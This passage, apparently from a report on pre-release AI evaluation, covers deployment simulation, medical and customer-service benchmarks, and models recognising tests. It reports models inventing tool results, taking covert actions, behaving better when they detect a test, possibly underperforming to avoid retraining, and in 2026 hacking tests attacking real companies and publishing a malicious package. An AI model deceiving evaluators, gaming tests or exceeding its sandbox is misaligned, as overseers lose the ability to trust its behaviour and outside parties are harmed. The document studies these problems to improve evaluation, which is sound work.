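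Evaluators can find more failures by choosing prompts likely to cause them. But they can then no longer tell how often the failures happen in use, because they don't know how their prompts relate to ordinary ones.

The same arithmetic applies to each language separately. Five hundred refusals in English put no statistical limit on the failure rate in Amharic. If the evaluator added 50 requests in Amharic and the model refused all of them, it could still be failing on nearly 6% of such requests. She would need 500 refusals in Amharic to match the English limit, and 500 more for every other language she wanted to cover as well. Pooling the languages would give a smaller limit for the average failure rate, but the average could hide a serious weakness in one language.

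### Replaying real conversations

Deployment Simulation is OpenAI's name for its method of having a new model write the next reply in real conversations with an older one. The researchers pick the user messages at random and make the model's environment as similar as possible to the finished product's. Three steps follow:

1. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
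2. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for every kind, and count the cases. The share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour is the forecast.
3. After release, apply the same grading instructions to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

Williams and colleagues applied the method to four models, using conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Eleven of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour concern harmful content, including hate, extremism and encouraging users to depend on the model emotionally. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing tool results or falsely claiming to be working on a task in the background.

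For three of the four models, the researchers made their "forecasts" after the fact. For GPT-5.4, they registered them publicly on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The published accuracy figures are for the April forecasts. Those forecasts were a fair test of whether the method can predict something its users don't know, but they came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

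OpenAI emphasises that the simulation correctly predicted the direction of large changes in harmful content 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the company's standard test. These percentages represent 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13.

Three of the standard test's six misses were for extremism. This failure is so rare that none of the models produced any extremist content in the test, so the test couldn't register a change in either direction. In real use, the rate rose from 0.1 per 100,000 replies to 2.0, fell to 0.8, then rose to 4.6. The simulation's clearest gain was in detecting these changes. On the other ten changes, the simulation was right nine times and the standard test seven times, a much smaller advantage that could be luck with so few cases.

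OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that the forecast rates were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5. To find out why some errors were much larger, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. This kept the model and the type of conversation the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment. They estimate that a perfect environment would have reduced the largest error from a factor of 21 to about 2.5.

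The open-ended search for new kinds of misbehaviour can find problems that a fixed list of tests misses. GPT-5.1 began using its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had looked something up, and no test covered this because nobody had thought of it. When the researchers later applied their search to a simulation of GPT-5.1's release, it found the behaviour. This was one success with a fairly common behaviour, so it doesn't show how well the search would find a rare one.

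### How often a model takes a replay for a test

Replayed conversations also look more like real use to the model, which matters because models may behave differently when they think someone is testing them. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, in three ways. They showed GPT-5.2 a record of a conversation or task and asked whether it came from real use or a test. They also searched the model's reasoning during the original conversation or task for signs that it thought someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), and for any reasoning about how people oversee or grade it.

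| Source of the record | Called a test when asked | Mentioned a test of alignment | Reasoned about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

Scheming means secretly working against the people in charge of the system. The model seems to have recognized most of the tests by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions. Most of the real conversations it misjudged involved users who were trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

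The columns measure different things. GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every test when asked, but it mentioned being tested for alignment in only about a quarter of the scheming tests and almost never in the other tests. It may have noticed some tests without mentioning them.

The replays in this comparison were also easier to make convincing than those used for a real forecast, because GPT-5.2 was continuing from its own earlier replies. In a real forecast, a new model has to continue from an older model's replies, and it might detect that they don't sound like its own.

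Agents are harder to replay because their tools depend on files and websites that keep changing, and because an untested model could damage live systems. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI employees working with Codex, the company's programming agent. A judge model then saw a real and an imitated version of the same session and had to pick the real one. At first, the judge picked the imitation only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The same model, GPT-5.4, imitated the tools and judged the result, so a different judge might have spotted signs of imitation that GPT-5.4 missed.

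### What a replay still leaves out

Some failures are too rare for even this method to detect. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages, and still recommends red-teaming and other targeted tests for rare but severe harm. A misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet must be more common to be found. The researchers assume that their search will find any new kind of misbehaviour that appears at least ten times in a sample. With the roughly 700,000 real conversations they examined after GPT-5.4's release, they could rule out only new kinds that occur more often than about once in 35,000 replies.

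Besides business and programming traffic, the researchers excluded temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. People who plan to do harm may be more likely than others to use temporary chats or withhold that permission. If so, the forecasts would be too low for the requests that worry evaluators most, and a larger sample from the same source wouldn't correct this.

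A replay includes each language in proportion to its use. This works for estimating an overall rate, but it may leave few examples of any one language. If one message in 1,000 were in Amharic, a sample of 200,000 would include about 200 Amharic messages. Even if the model handled all 200 safely, it could still be failing on 1.5% of Amharic messages. The published forecasts combine all languages.

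The simulation also stops after one reply, so it doesn't show how a user would respond to the new model or whether anyone would act on a dangerous answer. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments, but this didn't noticeably improve their forecasts.

Comparing the forecasts with real use can't reveal every mistake in the grading, because the same automated graders score both. If a grader consistently fails to recognise some kind of deception, those cases will be missing from both the forecast and the rate measured in real use, so the two will still match. The graders also rely on the new model's written reasoning to detect some kinds of dishonesty. A future model whose reasoning was harder to read, or left out important steps, could appear more honest than it was.

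Outside evaluators don't have access to the developer's conversations, so the researchers repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024 while using earlier versions of ChatGPT. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Estimates from WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category about 64% of the time, which is better than chance but not reliable enough to base a release decision on.

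These conversations can't show how people will use a model for things its predecessors couldn't do. When a new model can handle longer tasks, or its developer connects it to people's bank accounts, users will start to make requests that don't appear in the old conversations. World events and seasonal habits can also change what people ask. OpenAI's releases in this period were all from the GPT-5 series, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do. They suggest using the most recent conversations, which would help with gradual changes in use but not with requests that nobody has made yet.

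## False assumptions about the people who use the system

OpenAI's replayed conversations end with the model's reply, before anyone reads or acts on it. In medicine, a correct reply does little good unless the patient understands it. Suppose a developer finds that a chatbot names a correct condition in 95% of written medical cases, and announces that people who consult it will usually find out what is wrong with them. The announcement assumes that patients will describe their symptoms as fully as the written cases do, and that they will pick out the right answer from what the chatbot tells them. In a randomised trial at the University of Oxford, people often did neither.

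### The Oxford trial

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which *Nature Medicine* published. The researchers recruited 1,298 people online to match the demographics of UK adults and gave them medical scenarios that doctors had written. In one, a 20-year-old engineering student gets a crippling headache on a night out with friends. The scenario contains an important clue (it hurts to look down) and some distractions (he drinks regularly and has just finished his exams), according to VentureBeat's *Just add humans*. He has a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) and should go straight to an emergency department.

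The researchers randomly assigned some participants to use a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. Everyone then had to say what condition might explain the symptoms and what to do about it, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

When researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%, according to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*. Participants using the same models identified a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases, compared with 47.0% for the control group, which had no chatbot. They identified the right action in at most 44.2% of cases, which was no better than the control group.

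The models alone outscored the people using them by about 60 points at naming the condition, but by only 12 at choosing the action. The second gap is small partly because the models weren't very good at choosing actions. The action probably matters more for safety, since doctors can diagnose someone who gets to hospital in time.

Some participants left relevant details out of their messages to the model. One, whose scenario described gallstones, told Command R+ about severe stomach pains that lasted up to an hour and seemed to follow a takeaway, but didn't mention where the pain was. The model suggested indigestion, and the participant gave that as the answer. Others received the right answer but didn't use it. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, but participants named one only about half as often.

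The models were also partly responsible. According to The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*, they suggested 2.2 conditions on average, and participants adopted about 1.33 of them, of which only about a third were correct. GPT-4o treated nearly identical symptoms as an emergency in one conversation and as a minor headache in another. Bean and colleagues report that participants struggled to tell the good information in a reply from the bad.

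The trial also simplified real use. Its participants acted out an illness from a script. Someone with real gallstones doesn't need to remember from a page where it hurts, but may be in too much pain to write a careful message, so the role-play could have made the results look either better or worse. The models had no system prompt and are now old. None was a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. One of the trial's researchers, a GP, writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer models used for triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care) suggest the same problems remain, but gives no figures.

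One way to make the original test more realistic without recruiting anyone is to use a simulated user, a language model that plays the part of a person. The Oxford researchers tried this by instructing a model to act as a patient, put the scenario into everyday language, keep its messages short, and avoid using medical knowledge or inventing symptoms. These simulated patients identified a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, which is much closer to the human result than 94.9% but still about 26 points above it. Simulated patients are a common way of testing medical chatbots (Salisbury, 2026, *AI medical chatbots*).

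### Dividing the gap among assumptions

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions*, used the trial's data to estimate how much each false assumption contributes to the gap. They set out the method in more detail in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*. If *R*_B is the model's error rate on the benchmark and *R*_D is the error rate in deployment, then

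*R*_D − *R*_B = Σ Γ_a

where Γ_a is the contribution of assumption *a*, and the sum runs over all the assumptions that separate the benchmark from deployment. For naming conditions, the error rates are about 5% and 66%, so the contributions have to add up to 61 percentage points.

To find them, the researchers start from the benchmark and replace one assumed condition at a time with the real one:

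| Who describes the symptoms, and how | Who gives the final answer | Correct | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, in one complete message | Model | 95% | – |
| Patients, in one message | Model | 83% | 12 points |
| Patients, over several messages | Model | 64% | 19 points |
| Patients, over several messages | Patient | 34% | 30 points |

The first two drops come from what Raman and colleagues call task assumptions, which are assumptions that the benchmark's conversations resemble those in deployment. An evaluator can test these by collecting real conversations and comparing them with the benchmark's. The last drop comes from an outcome assumption, which is an assumption that what the benchmark scores corresponds to what matters. Here the benchmark scores the model's answer, but the patient decides what to do. Conversations don't record what people do afterwards, so an evaluator has to observe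 that directly.

The paper formally defines a task assumption as one that an evaluator can check by testing statistically whether prompts and responses have the same distribution in the benchmark as in deployment. Taken literally, this definition is too strict to be very useful. The two distributions will never be identical, so a large enough sample will always reveal a difference, while a small sample may miss an important one. The drop in the score is more informative because it shows whether the difference matters.

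### How far to trust the three numbers

The size of each contribution depends on the order of the steps, as the paper acknowledges. Suppose a doctor's complete description produces a correct answer 95% of the time whether it arrives in one message or in five. Someone who changed the number of messages first would find no drop, and would then attribute all 31 points to the patients' wording. The paper aims only for a rough ranking of assumptions and suggests treating an assumption as important if its contribution is large in several orders, but it gives numbers for only one order.

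The two task assumptions together account for 31 points in either order, but only if both come before the patient's decision. In the last two rows of the table, patients name a relevant condition about 53% as often as the model does (34 ÷ 64). If that ratio also held for answers based on the doctors' descriptions, patients would name a relevant condition in about 50% of cases (0.53 × 95%). The patient's decision would then account for about 45 points instead of 30, and the task assumptions for about 16 instead of 31.

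Better benchmarks could close only about half of the gap, according to Raman and colleagues. This holds whichever order is correct, because someone improving a benchmark can change only the conversations. That would lower the benchmark's score from 95% to 64%, still 30 points above the result with people. But a developer deciding whether to work on the model's questions or on the clarity of its answers can't conclude from these figures that the two matter equally.

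The last 30 points are what remains after subtracting 31 from 61, so they include every difference between the benchmark and the trial that the first two steps missed. Raman and colleagues say they reflect whether patients follow what the model tells them. But if a model mentions the right condition alongside a wrong one, the patient has no single answer to follow. An evaluator could detect this from the conversations alone and, for instance, give less credit to a correct suggestion that comes with several incorrect ones. Part of the remainder may therefore belong with the task assumptions. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the two categories are ends of a spectrum and that testing some assumptions may need both kinds of data.

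It also warns that its numbers come from one study and may not hold elsewhere. Even a correct decomposition would not show whether releasing the chatbot would do harm. To find that out, a developer would have to compare the users' results with the control group's 47.0%. If people without a chatbot had identified only 20% of conditions, the gap would still be 61 points, but the chatbot would have helped its users.

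### Two other medical studies

The paper applies the same distinction to two other studies. In 2024, Hager and colleagues compared language models' results on medical licensing exams with their diagnoses from real patients' records in the MIMIC-IV dataset. Performance fell by up to 15% on the patient records. An exam question contains everything needed to answer it, but a clinician has to decide what to find out next. This is a false task assumption, and the researchers could expose it with existing records, without observing anyone using the models.

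Abaluck and colleagues (2026) studied health workers who had a language model's help deciding which patients to test for conditions such as malaria. The workers reconsidered their diagnoses and the tests they had ordered, and rated the notes written with the model's help more favourably. Yet they got no better at giving tests to the patients who needed them. An evaluator who relied on the workers' opinions would have wrongly assumed that advice they liked also improved their decisions. More realistic conversations wouldn't have corrected this mistake, because the conversations were already real. The evaluator would have needed to measure the workers' testing decisions.

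The paper calls the more realistic result in each study "deployment performance", which overstates how realistic these results are. The Oxford participants weren't ill, and the patients in MIMIC-IV had already been treated. The studies are still tests, though they rest on fewer false assumptions than an exam does.

### Simulated customers

Simulated users have become common in benchmarks for agents, where the conversation has to go on for long enough for the agent to get something done. The most studied example is τ-bench, in which an agent handles customer-service requests for a shop or an airline. A language model plays the customer, following written instructions such as to return an order or book a flight. The agent succeeds if the company's database ends up in the expected state. (For the shop, it also has to give the customer any information that the task requires.)

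Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, tested the same agent, GPT-5.2, with 451 people as customers and with models simulating customers. On 165 tasks, the agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%.

Simulated customers made the agent's job easier. They tended to give their full name, email address and order number up front, while a person might just ask for help with a return. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, and almost none were short. People sometimes accused the agent of being ridiculous, while simulated customers were more likely to politely suggest trying something else.

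Developers had specially trained four models to imitate users or write more like people. The agent succeeded less often with these models than with real customers. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following the role-play instructions rather than to greater realism. One model sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

Changing the prompt doesn't reliably fix this. When the researchers rewrote GPT-5-mini's prompt to reflect what they had learned about people, some of its habits became more human. But its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and the agent's success rates with GPT-5-mini moved further from its success rates with people. The experiment covered only 50 tasks, so a better prompt may exist.

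Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that tests with simulated customers can underestimate or overestimate how often an agent succeeds with people. They recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to carry out 18 of the shop's tasks with GPT-4o as the agent. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from those the agent never completed with a simulated customer to those it always completed, so its average success rate in simulation was 50%. Its average with the American participants was similar, at 45.2%, but the differences were larger at some levels of difficulty. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks it never completed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on those it completed 60% of the time in simulation.

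The first difference may be partly an artifact of how the researchers chose the tasks. They ran each task five times, and some tasks that failed all five times might have succeeded on a sixth. This wouldn't explain the second difference, although there were only three tasks at each level.

An average can also hide which customers a simulation represents poorly. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the difference was 19 points. The simulation's predictions were typically off by 11.7 points for Standard American English and 20.3 points for African American Vernacular English. A developer who relied on the simulation would have overlooked the customers the agent served worst.

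Seshadri and colleagues also examined 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people to see who had caused the failure. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people. People misunderstood something or followed only part of their instructions more often than simulated customers did. A developer who used the simulated failures to decide what to fix would concentrate on the agent's mistakes and might not notice that it handles confused customers badly.

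These studies measured whether an agent completes ordinary errands, so their numbers may not apply to tests for harm. But the multi-message safety tests that Anthropic recommends also use a language model as the user. If a simulated scammer gives up as politely as a simulated customer, the model under test will look safer than it is. Evaluators can instruct the simulated user to keep pushing, but they would need to compare it with real attackers to find out whether it pushes in the same way.

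Some benchmark designers check their simulated users, but not always for resemblance to real people. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores the simulated customer separately from the agent, checking for faults such as revealing information too early, inventing facts or ending the conversation too soon. It measures whether the simulation follows its instructions and makes no claim about whether it resembles a person. For *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), a benchmark of medical consultations, two senior physicians read 32 conversations with simulated patients and judged the patients' messages consistent with the medical records and plausible for a real patient.

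Plausible messages from simulated users don't guarantee accurate results. A simulated patient who always mentions where the pain is could pass a plausibility check every time, because some real patients do mention it. The error would show up only in the proportion of patients who mention it, or in how often the chatbot reached the right diagnosis. As a cheaper alternative to repeating every task with people, Zhou and colleagues suggest that evaluators compare agents on all the tasks with simulated users, have people carry out a smaller set of easy and hard ones, and report whether the ranking of the agents stays the same.

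### Testing the assumptions in stages

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* proposes a procedure, modelled on the phases of a clinical trial, that leaves the most expensive tests until last. The paper calls it staged evaluation:

1. Compare the benchmark with the intended use and list the assumptions that may not hold, using a form called a BenchmarkCard that the benchmark's designers have filled in.
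2. Collect data on the task assumptions, such as a sample of patients' own messages.
3. Measure how far the score drops when real conditions replace the assumed ones. If it drops a lot, improve the model and test again.
4. Rank the outcome assumptions by how much they could matter and how much evidence already exists about them.
5. Test the most important ones by observing people, in a randomised trial if necessary.

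For the Oxford chatbots, a developer would first add patients' wording and longer conversations to the benchmark, which would have revealed half the gap without a trial. The developer would then find out how often patients follow the advice. If they nearly always do, measuring the quality of the advice is enough. If not, the developer has to measure the patients' decisions, or find something easier to measure that reliably predicts them. The developer could also change the product so that the assumption becomes true, for example by reminding patients what the chatbot recommended.

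The paper argues that testing the task assumptions need not be burdensome, because it takes only a few samples from the place of use, and an evaluator who finds that an assumption holds can use a simpler test from then on. A small sample is enough to detect large drops. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% to 83%, an evaluator needs about 100 cases of each kind. But the procedure also requires evidence that the remaining drops are small, which takes far more cases. Detecting a fall from 95% to 93% with the same reliability takes about 2,200 of each kind. A developer needs to know that an assumption is nearly right before going on to the next stage, so a small sample is not enough.

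Trials with people cost even more, and they take so long that the models may be out of date by the time the results appear. The paper suggests a public database of completed trials, where evaluators could look up which assumptions others have already tested. It would work best for facts about people that stay the same from one model to the next. For example, the Oxford participants came away from a conversation with a right answer 53% of the time. If that rate stays the same across models, a developer could apply it to a new chatbot without running another trial. But it might equally depend on how clear the answers from GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ were, in which case the developer would have to measure it again for each new model.

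## False assumptions about the test itself

Trials with real patients and customers can correct false assumptions about users, but evaluators also make assumptions about the test itself. They usually assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. When they test its ability to hack, they also assume that nothing it does can affect anyone outside the test. Developers and evaluators have reported evidence against both assumptions, and the second publicly proved false in the summer of 2026.

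### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to ask the model, as Williams and colleagues did with GPT-5.2. The blog pytholic gives results for four models, scored by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing scores 0.5. GPT-4o scored 0.795 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.834, so Claude ranked about one pair in six wrongly. People scored 0.921. All four models are now old, and GPT-5.2 identified nearly every test.

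But asking a model whether it is being tested suggests the answer. If you ask someone whether yesterday's phone call was a scam, they may think of signs they missed during the call. In the same way, a model may recognize a test when an evaluator asks about it, even if the possibility never occurred to it during the task. The method also relies on the model answering honestly, which is a weakness if the evaluator suspects it of deception.

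Evaluators can search a model's written reasoning for unprompted remarks about being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, did this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). The two organisations built 26 evaluations for covert actions, such as withholding information that matters for a task, and trained o3 and o4-mini not to take such actions. After the training, the rate at which o3 mentioned being tested rose from 2.3% to 4.5%, and o4-mini's rose from 0.9% to 5.5%. In a separate experimental training run at OpenAI, the rate rose from 2% to 20.6%. That run focused on capabilities, so training that doesn't target scheming can also make models mention tests more often.

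Counting a model's remarks about being tested misses cases where it recognises a test but doesn't write so. In a post on automated audits, Anthropic draws its main case studies from transcripts in which the model never mentions being in an evaluation, and warns that this is "far from enough" to rely on.

The number of comments a model makes about being tested can also rise for reasons that have little to do with awareness. Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from Anthropic, made about 30% more of these comments than Claude Opus 4.6, according to hugobowne's summary in *Evaluation Awareness*. Anthropic attributed this mostly to Mythos Preview refusing more often and phrasing its refusals differently. The clear cases of awareness appeared mainly in the most extreme scenarios.

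Researchers with access to a model's internals can also search the numbers it computes while processing text for a pattern (a "vector") that distinguishes tests from ordinary conversations. They can then suppress that pattern and see how the model behaves. Anthropic tried this with several vectors on one of its models, according to a system card passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, a page of forum comments. Suppressing one vector, "Testing vs. Conversation", made the model mention tests less often and moderately increased its misaligned behaviour. The rate rose above the normal rates of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 but stayed below that of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

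Anthropic also suppressed random patterns as a control, and these had much smaller effects, so the increase probably wasn't just a result of disturbing the model. But most of the other awareness vectors had small effects too. The experiment can't show whether those vectors had little to do with recognising tests or whether the model could still recognise a test by some route that the researchers hadn't found. Outside evaluators may not be able to repeat the experiment, because it requires access that developers don't always give them. A commenter on the same page guesses that Apollo didn't have that access.

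### Recognising a test and acting differently

A model can recognise every test without distorting the results, as long as it behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. When asked, GPT-5.2 called every task in SWE-Bench a test, but this doesn't matter if it writes the same code for a real customer.

Suppose that a model recognises a share *a* of the tests it takes. It misbehaves at a rate *x* when it recognises the test and at a rate *y* when it doesn't. The evaluator will measure a misbehaviour rate of

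*a* × *x* + (1 − *a*) × *y*.

If the model never suspects a test in real use, and nothing else differs, the real rate is *y*. The evaluation then underestimates it by

*a* × (*y* − *x*).

For example, a model that recognises 80% of tests, and misbehaves in 1% of those and 5% of the others, will have a measured rate of 1.8% and a real rate of 5%. The error disappears if the model recognises no tests (*a* = 0) or misbehaves equally often whether or not it recognises them (*x* = *y*). The 20.6% figure from OpenAI's training run is evidence about *a*, but not about whether *x* and *y* differ.

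Simply comparing the runs in which a model mentions a test with those in which it doesn't is a poor way to find out whether recognizing a test changes its behavior. The model may recognize the test in some runs without mentioning it. And if models mostly notice extreme scenarios, as Mythos Preview did, the two groups of runs will differ in how much they tempt the model to misbehave.

The Decoder reports that when Apollo and OpenAI removed test awareness from a model's reasoning, it took more covert actions, and when they added awareness, it took fewer. This is good evidence that recognising a test changed what these models did, because the scenario stayed the same. The Decoder infers that the models may have improved after training less because they were genuinely aligned than because they had learned how to take tests.

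The size of the improvement suggests that test awareness isn't the only cause. Training reduced o3's rate of covert actions from 13.0% to 0.4%, a fall of 12.6 points, while the rate at which it remarked on being tested rose by only 2.2 points. Even if awareness prevented a covert action in every additional case with such a remark, that would explain only about a sixth of the fall. For o4-mini, covert actions fell by 8.4 points and remarks rose by 4.6, so awareness measured this way could explain just over half. Apollo and OpenAI say that greater awareness probably caused part of the reduction. They can't say how much, because the models could also have recognized tests without writing it down, which might account for some of the rest.

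Models could also act differently in tests of what they can do. *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview by the think tank IAPS, describes a model that underperforms on a test of dangerous abilities because a high score might lead to more scrutiny or retraining. In a test of its tendencies, the same model might act more honestly or cooperatively than usual. Both behaviors would make the model look safer than it is.

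OpenAI's researchers have since begun to study a broader behavior, which they call metagaming. They define it as reasoning about feedback or oversight "outside of the narrative of the scenario", whether the model is in training, evaluation or deployment. A model that reasons about how a grader will score its answer is metagaming even if a real customer asked the question. OpenAI found that this reasoning increased during some capabilities-focused training, in games and capability tests as well as alignment tests. It does no harm in itself, but a model would need it to evade monitoring.

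According to the news outlet RBC-Ukraine, OpenAI reported in late 2026 that models with higher rates of metagaming heeded warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. The tests therefore made these models' behaviour look worse than it was, which complicates the worry that models behave well only in tests. RBC-Ukraine gives no figures, so it isn't clear how large the difference was or how closely the tests matched the real work.

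### How well developers support their assessments

Anthropic published two risk reports in 2026, and both rely partly on how its models behaved in tests. The February *Risk Report* (2026) cited pre-release alignment assessments in its argument about the risk of sabotage. The August report discusses the weakness of this evidence in more detail. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, it accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that Anthropic's measures of this awareness are imperfect. Models may also know more about how Anthropic monitors them than the company thinks. Anthropic adds that a model could underperform on a test because someone told it to, because it was reluctant to behave dishonestly, or because it wanted to improve its chances of release.

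Anthropic nonetheless concludes that awareness only partially undermines its assessments. Zvi doubts this in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document. He argues that awareness could undermine the assessments considerably, and much more if the model is dangerously misaligned.

An evaluator who studies *x* and *y* in models that turn out to be harmless learns only how harmless models respond to a test. A harmful model would have more reason to behave differently when it recognised a test, so the difference between *x* and *y* could be largest in the models the assessment is meant to catch. Measurements on harmless models would then underestimate the error.

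Zvi also sees a circularity in Anthropic's argument, much of which depends on the claim that its models are bad at hiding what they are doing. Anthropic supports this claim with evaluations in which models struggled to conceal their actions or reason without leaving traces, but a model that was good at hiding things might also hide this ability in the evaluations. Zvi thinks the claim is probably true for now and finds some reassurance in other evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its conclusions would fail if the claim were false.

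METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It also recommended investigating evaluation awareness more deeply. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, also argued in July 2026 that the reliability of these assessments is weakly supported.

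Pan criticizes the evidence for the models' safety, so the models could be safe even if the criticism is right. A developer could respond by training a model to misbehave secretly and checking whether its own assessment catches that model. This would test the assessment, although an assessment that catches a model trained to misbehave might still miss one that came to misbehave by accident.

Developers mostly respond by trying to make their tests more realistic. Kumari reports that Anthropic now bases some scenarios on real internal transcripts and gives them realistic infrastructure. OpenAI says that test environments should become as realistic as possible. The argument for this is strong. The error is *a* × (*y* − *x*), so an evaluator can reduce it by making tests harder to recognise, without knowing how differently the model behaves when it recognises one.

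But the evaluator has to measure *a* to show that it has fallen, and fewer remarks may only mean that the test has made the model quieter. Anthropic therefore also wants arguments that don't depend on realistic tests, such as those based on monitoring models in use. Monitoring captures real behaviour, but it can only find a problem after release. OpenAI combines fixed tests and observation of real use with AI agents that search for misbehaviour. OpenAI says that what these agents find depends on their access and resources and doesn't show how often the problems occur in practice.

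### Tests with an unintended connection to the internet

Realism has another drawback in hacking tests. If a practice target looks just like a real company's system, a model that accidentally reaches a real one has little evidence that it has left the exercise.

Many of these tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the evaluator hides a piece of information (the flag) on another machine and the model has to break in and find it. Three groups of such tests went wrong in 2026. One involved Irregular, a firm that tests models for several developers. Another took place inside OpenAI, and a third at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). They differ in which assumption failed:

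| Test | Access to the internet | What the evaluator wrongly assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular's tests for Anthropic and OpenAI | Open by mistake | There was no connection |
| OpenAI's internal test | Blocked | The models could not get past the block |
| AISI's tests | Open on purpose | Agents would use the connection only as intended |

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test and reached Hugging Face. In response, Anthropic looked for similar cases in its own hacking tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a Claude model entered the real systems of an outside organisation (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The earliest was in April.

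In all six runs, Anthropic's prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access. The machines in fact had a live connection, and Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up.

Three different models were involved, each in a different exercise:

- Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company whose name matched a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company instead, and obtained passwords and several hundred rows of data.
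- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, where it remained for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it, including one that belonged to a security company, whose systems the model then entered.
- An unreleased research model could not reach its fictional target, so it looked for others online and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

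Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and told Irregular and the organisations four days later. The two organisations it could reach hadn't noticed anything.

OpenAI's models had undergone the same kind of test. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that one of them had attacked a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target. OpenAI (2026) reports that its models were also told they had no internet access. Irregular has found no effects beyond that site's data, but OpenAI says the firm's audit is still under way.

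These disclosures aren't independent evidence of how often such tests go wrong. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces them to one issue in a single evaluation scenario that several customers used. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that its three incidents each involved a different scenario. Irregular's account focuses on the company that was affected because of its name, and says more generally that most of the problems it found came from controls on internet access. One faulty connection could have affected several scenarios, but neither Irregular nor Anthropic explains the discrepancy.

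The incidents were rare enough to escape casual checks. Irregular says they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic found them in about one in 23,500 of the runs it reviewed. Someone who read 500 randomly chosen transcripts of those runs would have had a 98% chance of finding no incidents. Transcripts of hacking tests are also full of suspicious activity by design, so an automatic monitor has to distinguish an attack on the wrong target from many attacks on the intended one.

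### An error and a deliberate fiction in the same prompt

Some of what these models read was deliberately false. The evaluators invented the company to simplify the problem, much as a physics teacher ignores friction, so nobody would correct the prompt on learning that the company is fictional.

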